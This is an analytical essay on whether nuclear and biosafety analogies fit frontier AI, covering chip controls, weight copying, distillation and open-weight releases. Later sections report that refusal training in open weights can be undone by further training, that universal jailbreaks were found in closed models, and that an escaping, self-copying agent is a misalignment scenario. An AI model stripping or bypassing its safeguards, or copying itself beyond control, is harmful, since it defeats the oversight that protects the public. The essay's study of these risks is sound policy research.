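# Whether Nuclear and Biosafety Analogies Mislead about Frontier AI Risk

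## What is being compared, and what is each comparison meant to show?

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, and since 2023 some of these companies' leaders have compared the dangers of their work to those of nuclear technology and deadly pathogens. Critics reply that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, that anyone can copy a finished model, and that a technology with so many ordinary uses should not be compared to the bomb. In this dispute, "nuclear" can refer to a warhead, a power station, or a system of treaties and inspectors.

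### Models, fissile material and containment laboratories

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers run text and other data through it on a cluster of many thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After weeks or months of this, developers train the model further on ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that runs. Developers don't program each ability individually, so they learn what the model can do largely by testing it afterwards.

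Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, with as many copies at once as the chips allow. ("Compute" refers both to computing operations and to the chips that perform them.) Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify.

Fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons that split further nuclei. Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are the isotope that can do this, so a state that wants a bomb must enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges, or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extraction,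 so civil and military programmes look different from outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that civilian material is not diverted to military use.

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four tiers of laboratory containment. BSL-1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and an open bench with a sink is enough. BSL-4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus, and staff work in air-supplied suits or at sealed cabinets. Laboratories choose the tier based on what biologists already know about the organism. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on this scheme. Higher levels require stricter safeguards for AI models.

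### Three claims that one comparison can carry

People use these comparisons to support three claims, and one can be true while another is false. The *scale claim* is that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The *few-sites claim* is that one developer, or one group with a stolen or downloaded model, could cause such harm even if everyone else used AI very little. The *control claim* is that the methods that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons or kept pathogens inside laboratories would also work for AI.

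If a criminal group stole the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and ran it on rented chips, it could cripple a hospital that has never bought any AI software. The nuclear comparison holds for the few-sites claim, because a nuclear-armed state can likewise destroy a city that has never used nuclear power. It fails for the control claim. Stolen enriched uranium is a fixed quantity, and an inspector can notice that it is missing from the owner's stock, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and can keep making copies. The objection that AI has no fissile material is therefore a valid point against inspecting AI on the nuclear model, but it doesn't show that the hospital is safe.

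### Who made the comparisons

People were comparing AI to nuclear technology before the current models existed. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that Bill Gates had already named the two in 2019 as rare cases of technologies that are both promising and dangerous. The comparison became a policy proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant systems far beyond human-level general AI. An international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable,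 and they wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be exempt from licences and audits.

In the same text, the three conceded that the cost of building such a system falls every year and that the number of builders is rising fast. They gave this as a reason to go ahead, since stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime. But if crossing a fixed threshold keeps getting cheaper, the agency they proposed will also have more projects to inspect each year.

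The best-known comparison came eight days later, when the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signing committed them to something close to the scale claim, but not to any view about inspectors or thresholds. Even on scale the sentence is modest, because it only ranks priorities. The Center's own headline went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

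António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, while Altman also suggested a version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants. Hassabis's proposals have changed. Horowitz and Kahn recount that when he was asked in an interview whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the first atomic bomb, he called for an international institution and held up the IAEA as a guide. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he asked instead for an American body, funded by industry and overseen by government, to review frontier models before release. By October he was again urging an international body, this time to set standards for safe development and use, as ABC Color reported in *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026).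 The July proposal borrows much less from the nuclear case than the 2023 one did, because a body that tests products before release relies on developers' cooperation, which the law can compel, rather than on counting scarce material.

Objections followed almost immediately. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an expert comment published on Wired-Gov in June 2023, argued that the parallel was distorting the conversation about regulation. The following year *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), challenged the scale claim. It argues that AI is less like the sudden blast of a nuclear war than like nuclear winter, the global disruption that could follow, and its examples are disinformation, polarisation and the erosion of trust. Harms of this sort could still be large, since a nuclear winter could kill more people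 than the explosions. But they build up through wide use, while the few-sites claim is about harms that don't require it.

### When a difference matters

AI differs from plutonium in dozens of ways, but philosophers who study analogical argument have explained why most of these differences don't invalidate the comparison.

Counting every similarity in an analogy's favour and every difference against it gives absurd results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha repeats an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments share the same logical properties, yet nobody should expect congruent lines to gather in groups because swans of one colour do. In 1966 Mary Hesse proposed a stricter condition, that an analogy fails if the new case lacks an essential property or causal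 relation of the familiar one. Bartha thinks this is on the right track but too strict, because it ignores what the comparison is for. Since the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, a mathematician may reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, even though rectangles and boxes differ in many essential ways.

Bartha's own account has two requirements. First, in the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature that the argument carries over. Second, there must be no "critical disanalogy", meaning a known difference in something that connection relied on. For the rectangles, this means writing out the proof and seeing which of its assumptions fail in three dimensions.

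The same procedure works for AI, with a causal explanation in place of the proof. The steps are to state the claim, explain why it is true of nuclear weapons or pathogens, and check whether AI lacks any feature the explanation relies on. Other differences don't matter, because the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give the fullest list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, it has no input that a cartel of states could withhold from others, and its strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. Even the crudest warhead transforms a country's position, which they argue is why Iran's nuclear ambitions drew Israeli and American air strikes in 2025. Nuclear nonproliferation, the policy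 of limiting how many actors obtain the weapon, relies partly on this sharp line, since governments can agree on what they are trying to prevent. If AI has no such line, a control regime that relies on one would struggle. This difference does not affect the claim about scale, because the number of people a nuclear war would kill depends on yields, targets and numbers of warheads, not on whether strategic value comes in steps. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give its creator an all-or-nothing advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

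Detection is a second case. After the Soviet Union's first secret test, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive debris on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute, which finds the nuclear analogy partly useful, argues that no equivalent of those filters will register the first superintelligent system. An arms agreement between rivals needs some way to detect a breach, so this difference counts against the control claim. It does not reduce the worry that a few sites could do great harm, and if anything it makes that prospect worse.

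### The normal-technology thesis and the case of misuse

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed alternative to the nuclear picture. It argues that AI will change society the way electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades. It separates four stages that people tend to conflate: invention of new methods, innovation in products, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion through society. Methods may improve very fast, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

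Some of their evidence is historical: electric dynamos brought factories little gain for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners rebuilt their plants around the production line and reorganised the work. Their evidence from high-stakes settings includes Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals; one of its signals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so the figure is now less useful as a description of the present than as a reason to measure hours as well as users.

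Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it and much less when developers build it, so slow diffusion gives institutions time to react. If that were true of every kind of harm, the few-sites claim would be false. For accidents, they call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" and nuclear power the right one, because the harm from a reactor falls on the country that runs it and there was no race to build unsafe reactors. (They leave military AI out of their analysis.) By the test above, their comparison is good for accidents whose damage stays near the source. But the damage does not always stay there, and fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe. They also classify an AI agent that escapes and copies itself as misalignment, which they treat separately from accidents.

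They also oppose nonproliferation for AI and favour competition, including through open-weight releases. They are franker about the risk of this policy than many advocates of open models. They write that fostering open AI would help to govern a normal technology, but would risk unleashing a superintelligence that nobody controls if their forecast is wrong.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, explains that "normal" names a causal account of how technology affects society, not a category that some technologies belong to and others don't. Readers sometimes take the thesis to mean that AI is unexceptional, a reading the guide rejects. A startling new ability therefore does not refute the thesis. Deliberate misuse is a route to harm that skips the slow stages, so it would be a serious problem for anyone who relied on those stages for safety.

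Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly accept this. On 6 May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson published an essay that agreed with them about jobs but disagreed about danger, arguing that AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, appeared the same month. They note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. They say their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society prepares. They present this as a clarification, which is partly fair, since the 2025 essay already placed the main defences against misuse outside the model. It is still a large concession to the other side, because the dynamo's forty-year adoption no longer counts as evidence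 about misuse, and the few-sites claim survives unless defenders can keep up.

Kapoor and Narayanan use software security as evidence that defenders can benefit even when attackers have the same tools. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so software became safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a time in the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

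## Does AI have an equivalent of enriched uranium?

Schools and hospitals have more time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks if capable models are hard for attackers to get. The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. This makes fissile material the standard example of a chokepoint, an input that a technology needs and that a few parties can control. Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI has no such input, while defenders usually point to the specialised chips that train and run models.

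### Why the material matters more than the design

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret project to find out how far a country could get on published knowledge. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear weapon using only open sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which released newly declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, reports that the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give them hints. After about three years they had a design that a State Department official described as workable.

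James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and had the laboratory's computers. Unlike the scientists of the 1940s, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Frank thought that stolen blueprints would help a country less than people feared, because understanding is much harder to pass on than drawings. The experiment suggests that a government with good scientists could design a bomb, but it doesn't show that design is easy, and the government would still have to build the bomb.

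Such a government would be short of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In the experiment's own costing, plutonium production was the major expense, with the plants estimated at about $60 million and running costs at about $10 million a year. Those running costs included the wages of several hundred people, whereas the design had taken three. The Manhattan Project had the same imbalance. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.58 billion on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced fissile material, roughly 21 times the $74 million it had spent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

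Plants of this kind take years to build and are difficult to hide. Klyman and Piliero add that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. A chain reaction also requires a minimum amount of material, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller amount to sustain it. No improvement in design can eliminate this minimum, so inspectors have material to count.

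Nuclear safeguards use a unit called the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are accounting figures, though people often mistake them for the least a bomb requires. The agency uses them to decide how often to inspect, so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between two visits. If it halved the plutonium figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The official threshold is therefore partly a decision about budgets. Still, the figure for highly enriched uranium dates from 1980, and a regulator who had set a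 compute threshold that year would have had to revise it many times.

Control of fissile material only partly explains why nine countries have the bomb today rather than thirty. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that most states that could have built one weighed the drawbacks and decided against it. In 1963 a secret American study named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and by 1973 only China and Israel had done so. Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls, sanctions, the threat of force and, perhaps above all, a norm against acquiring the bomb. Inspectors missed a good deal, and in the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The need for fissile material slowed states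 down and made their efforts easier to detect, but diplomats still had to use the time and warning this gave them. A chokepoint for AI therefore doesn't need to stop or reveal every attempt to be as useful as the nuclear one.

### The case that AI has no such input

Horowitz and Kahn base their argument on excludability, or how far the holder of a resource can keep others from using it. They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which supplies nuclear materials to countries that want energy and refuses countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but technical knowledge and finished models do not, because people can copy and share them indefinitely and companies have a commercial reason to distribute their models widely.

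They concede that compute is the closest analogue to enriched uranium, but give several reasons why it is not close enough. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite American controls. The few firms that dominate the supply chain will not do so forever, and slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading quickly. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Finally, training on ever more compute might stop improving models, in which case advanced chips would no longer be the limiting input.

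Their contrast between nuclear technology and AI is partly overstated. They say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but natural uranium is fairly common and reactors make plutonium. The industrial capacity to turn uranium into weapons material is scarce, just as the capacity to make chips is scarce even though their raw material is mostly sand. Their remaining claim is that the chip bottleneck is easier to get around and will end sooner.

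Kapoor and Narayanan go further and write that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive even with one, requiring the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is so hard to do without. The core techniques of AI are well known, and they expect capable states to match the frontier within months. They regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure and do not object much to them, but they think such controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, since people who download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one over the internet do not need to train their own.

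That last point is their best, but it concerns access to finished models and leaves open whether training new ones has a physical bottleneck. Robichaud's history casts doubt on their other claim, that the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. Exporters drew up their first common list of sensitive items in 1974, after India's test, and the IAEA wrote much stricter inspection rules after the discoveries of the 1990s. Still, those governments were tightening rules about the same few materials, while chip regulators would have to redefine what they control.

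### Chips as the nearest equivalent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for chips. It compares the inputs to AI and finds that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, while skilled people are hard to measure and have civil liberties that limit regulation. Compute is easier to govern because an owner can exclude others from a chip by disconnecting it, and processing time used by one person is unavailable to another. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make them, and large collections of them are conspicuous.

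The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends heavily on three companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on these machines, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced class of chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia, an American company, designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. Horowitz and Kahn, although they draw the opposite conclusion, described the three companies' positions in much the same way in June 2025. Judged by the number of suppliers, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on a list overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers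 Group, a group of exporting states.

Large data centres have become easier to detect since early 2024, when one example of a large cluster was an Amazon machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw a little over 25 megawatts before cooling. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) illustrated the point with a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, and remarked that outsiders can detect and monitor both. A site of that size needs permits, as well as power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. But a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and developers might one day spread a training run over many smaller data centres.

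Some papers base policy proposals on the uranium analogy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. It argues that governments need not commit to either soon, because stricter export controls would keep the option open in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the goal "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that compute determines what an AI system can do much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield.

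Sastry and colleagues also compare chips to uranium in an appendix, but note that the match is slightly off. Uranium is the material an enrichment plant processes, whereas chips do the processing, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On this reading, the counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model. Nuclear inspectors monitor both the plant and its product, but copying a model removes nothing from its owner's stock, so nearly all the physical control of AI has to happen at the data centre, before training is finished. Sastry and colleagues similarly write that nothing in nuclear proliferation obviously parallels the release of model weights.

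### Smuggling, redesigned chips and substitutes

Each of these leaks affects a different kind of control. Chips are easier to smuggle than plutonium because they give off no radiation that port detectors could pick up. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China. These reports are good evidence that export controls don't completely stop people from getting chips, but without a count of the chips, we can't tell how much the controls still achieve.

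Whether AI chips are comparable to enriched uranium depends on what the buyer wants to do with them. In 2024 a company that hoped to train a frontier model needed tens of thousands of chips in one place, connected by fast cables, and enough power to run them. A few hundred smuggled chips would not have helped it much. But Sastry and colleagues estimated that running a single copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so a few hundred would be plenty for a criminal group that had stolen a model's weights. A small leak of chips therefore does limited damage to a policy about who trains the largest models, but it defeats a policy about who may run them. Even a small leak of enriched uranium is dangerous, because a person could lift one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

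Manufacturers can also get around a rule without breaking it. Klyman and Piliero complain that Nvidia has repeatedly circumvented American export controls. A rule about advanced chips has to define them by measurable features such as speed, so a company can design a chip just under the limit, and the government then has to move the limit. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year, because a threshold can become too strict as well as too loose. Uranium also has an official limit, at 20% uranium-235, and experts argue about how safe the material just below it is, but no company can design a new isotope to get around it.

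Substitution is the most serious of the three over the long run, and controls encourage it. Once Washington restricted sales, Chinese companies had a guaranteed market for domestic chips and a strong reason to build a supply chain without American parts. Huawei and others already design their own chips. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to be able to catch up eventually. Their chips can weaken the controls without matching the best foreign ones, because a developer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them and more electricity. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that factories could even make high-end chips without ASML's machines, though much less efficiently.

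A country that has no fissile material cannot compensate by using more of something else. Chip controls, by contrast, make AI development more expensive for a large state, but the state can still go ahead if it cares enough to bear the expense. A small company or a terrorist group could not build a chip industry, or hide a frontier-sized cluster for long. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is therefore strong against trying to keep a major power from building advanced AI, but much weaker against trying to limit the training of frontier models to a small number of organisations.

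### Uranium and chips compared

| Feature | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Power stations can do without weapons-grade material | The same chips serve drug research, office software and cyberattacks |
| Number in circulation | Small enough for inspectors to account for by the kilogram | Companies sell them by the million and rent them out by the hour |
| Substitutes | None for a nuclear weapon | Slower or home-made chips, at a higher cost |
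| Using it up | Reactors and weapons consume it | A chip can train one model after another |
| Fixed minimum | Physics sets one | None, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Detection | It is radioactive | A single chip is inconspicuous; a large cluster is not |

Writers on both sides focus on civilian use and substitutes, but it may matter more to an inspector that a training run does not use up chips. The operator of a nuclear plant declares how much material went in, came out and was lost on the way, and a shortfall may mean that somebody has taken some. But if an inspector counted the chips in a data centre every Monday, the operator could use them on Tuesday to train a model that a treaty forbids, and every chip would still be in its rack the following Monday. To catch the breach, the inspector would need records of what the operator had used the chips to compute.

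Those records contain trade secrets, customers' data and possibly military plans. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that monitoring workloads was probably too intrusive for rival states to accept with the techniques of the time, and that even counting the chips on site could reveal other sensitive information. Nuclear inspectors also learn things that states would like to hide, but measuring uranium reveals little about anything else. Robichaud argues that the IAEA knows what a safe civilian reactor looks like, whereas there is no agreement on which AI activities are unsafe, and many safety researchers worry about civilian systems as much as military ones. Inspectors would therefore need a rule for what to look for even if they could read every record.

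The lack of a fixed minimum also weakens the comparison because any limit on training compute has to fall as a given ability takes less compute to achieve, and some dangerous models may never come near the limit. Sastry and colleagues list small specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the weaknesses of their proposal. They still advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and ordinary business, and accept that some risky abilities will escape regulation as a result. The IAEA does not face this trade-off, because hardly any households or small firms have a use for highly enriched uranium.

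Chips are better suited to control than uranium in one respect, because access to them can be cut off remotely, while nobody can disable plutonium once it has left a facility. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer who breaks the rules and expel a hacker once they notice the intrusion. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, and arrangements under which several parties must consent before a risky training run goes ahead. They present many of these ideas as sketches that need more research, so the ideas justify funding experiments but are not yet a sound basis for a treaty.

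### What controls on chips can do

Governments can regulate large training runs through the chips they require. A government can require cloud companies to report their biggest customers, keep a register of where advanced chips go, and make developers accept safety tests in return for access to a cluster. This is close to the 2023 proposal by OpenAI's leaders for an authority that would oversee only projects above a threshold. It requires no seizures and can tolerate some smuggling, because it targets a modest number of companies with enormous data centers. Rival states could also use chips as the basis for a limited agreement about the largest sites, provided that each side let the other see enough of what ran there. Satellites could find the sites without anyone's permission, but they could not verify that either side was complying.

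Chip controls cannot enforce a ban on running models whose weights have already been published or stolen, because users need too few chips, of too ordinary a kind, for anyone to police. Chip controls also cannot permanently keep a determined state from gaining a capability. Horowitz and Kahn add that if open models close behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military work, states have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and controlling the most advanced hardware affects only a small part of what matters.

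Both camps expect controls on computing power to become less effective over time, but they draw different conclusions. Sastry and colleagues write that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of these controls, and that compute policy may affect when an ability becomes available more than whether it does. They want society to use the powerful computers it can govern to prepare defences against those it cannot. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country a window before its competitors catch up, and that the real policy question is how to use it. They would focus on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications, and they regard an "IAEA for AI" as a distraction. Sastry and colleagues think a chip-tracking system modelled loosely on nuclear safeguards is worth exploring even if it becomes less useful, partly because the nuclear version took decades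 and several crises to assemble.

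## What difference does it make that model weights can be copied?

Chip controls lose most of their effect once a model exists, because training a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing. By contrast, a country that has paid for a uranium enrichment plant still needs ore, electricity and time to produce each additional kilogram.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. *Kimi K3*, the technical summary that accompanies the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot AI stores the weights at about four bits each, so the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, can copy it in about 19 minutes.

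Running the model is harder, because the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory. A common accelerator (a specialised AI chip) has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2.8 terabytes takes 20 of them. At four bits per weight, about 10 would be enough, plus some memory for the text being processed. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, activating 16 of 896 blocks called experts. This saves much calculation but no memory, since the next fragment may need different blocks.

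A small company or a well-funded criminal group could obtain twenty accelerators, but these can serve only a limited number of users at once. A service with millions of users needs thousands of accelerators. Heavy use of a model isn't necessarily cheap just because its weights are open. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not price Kimi K3 as a discount substitute and charged $15 per million output tokens (fragments of text that the model writes). Copying the weights therefore does not spread the capacity to run the model at scale.

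Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses this point against people who fear open models. As 4o4-ai summarises his argument, they wrongly assume that someone who downloads the weights can match a model's real-world effectiveness without the compute and tools to run it. That is a good reply to the fear of a criminal gang running a hundred thousand copies, but a weaker one to the fear of a single well-chosen attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports an estimated cost per long attempt of $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These prices don't buy a successful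 attack, since GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, on a network that nobody was defending. But they are low enough that an attacker could afford many attempts.

### Release, theft and distillation

A capability can leave its developer by three routes, and the simplest is deliberate release. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the successor to GLM-5.2, showed 410,074 downloads in a month soon after the weights came out in August 2026. That figure counts requests for the file, so the number of people is smaller. The 37 compressed versions that other users had already posted are better evidence of spread. They need less memory, so they run on fewer chips, and they would remain available if Z.ai deleted its page.

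A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same file the developer has. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them online, and Meta never got them back. A spy agency that stole a frontier model would probably keep quiet, so the developer might never find out. One defence relies on the size of the file. A model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a company can cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the 2.8 terabytes in the example would take 26 days to get out instead of 37 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. The cap does not help if the developer chooses to release the weights.

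The third route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This does not require a copy of the file. Companies routinely distill their own models to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. They can also distill a competitor's model if the competitor sells access to it. Nuclear power has no counterpart to this, because a power company's customers cannot use the electricity they buy to rebuild the reactor.

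In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024. They allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development.

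Distillation is a standard technique. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it "legitimate and useful", so the dispute is over permission, disguise and scale. Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away the performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later, and R1 had been out since January. At least part of the list must therefore be wrong, though this doesn't clear the companies of the rest.

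The routes differ in what the recipient has to supply. Somebody who downloads or steals weights needs only enough chips to run them. A company that distils another developer's model needs a good model of its own to start from and a cluster to train it on, so chip controls can slow distillation but do little about theft or release. But distillation can copy the capabilities of a model that customers can use, even if the developer guards the weights perfectly. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would make distillation harder without stopping it.

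### What a developer cannot do after release

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still withdraw the model after release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies other people held.

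According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, control who uses it, monitor it for misuse, or fix flaws in its safeguards. Monitoring and user bans matter a good deal in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities. Nobody can compile such a report about a model that people run on their own computers.

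Some safeguards are copied along with the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded model still refuses at first. But AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse this by training the model a little more. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation says a user who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. In other cases there are few safeguards to remove. When the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

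Closed models' safeguards also fail. The same article mentions that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (phrasings that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model has the advantage of being able to patch it for every user at once, but how much this helps depends on whether the developer does so, and how quickly.

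Permanence is also one of the benefits of open weights that AISI lists, because it gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital or foreign ministry that had built its systems on Fable 5 lost them one June afternoon because of a letter from Washington. If it had run an open model on its own machines, the letter would have made no difference. No one can turn such a model off, which would have protected this customer but also creates the risk that worries AISI.

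### The case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made an influential version of the case in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He said a law that demands this guarantee therefore ends up restricting who may hold the weights. Large companies and governments would have the full models and decide what access to sell to everyone else, and this imbalance of power would itself be dangerous. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development alone.

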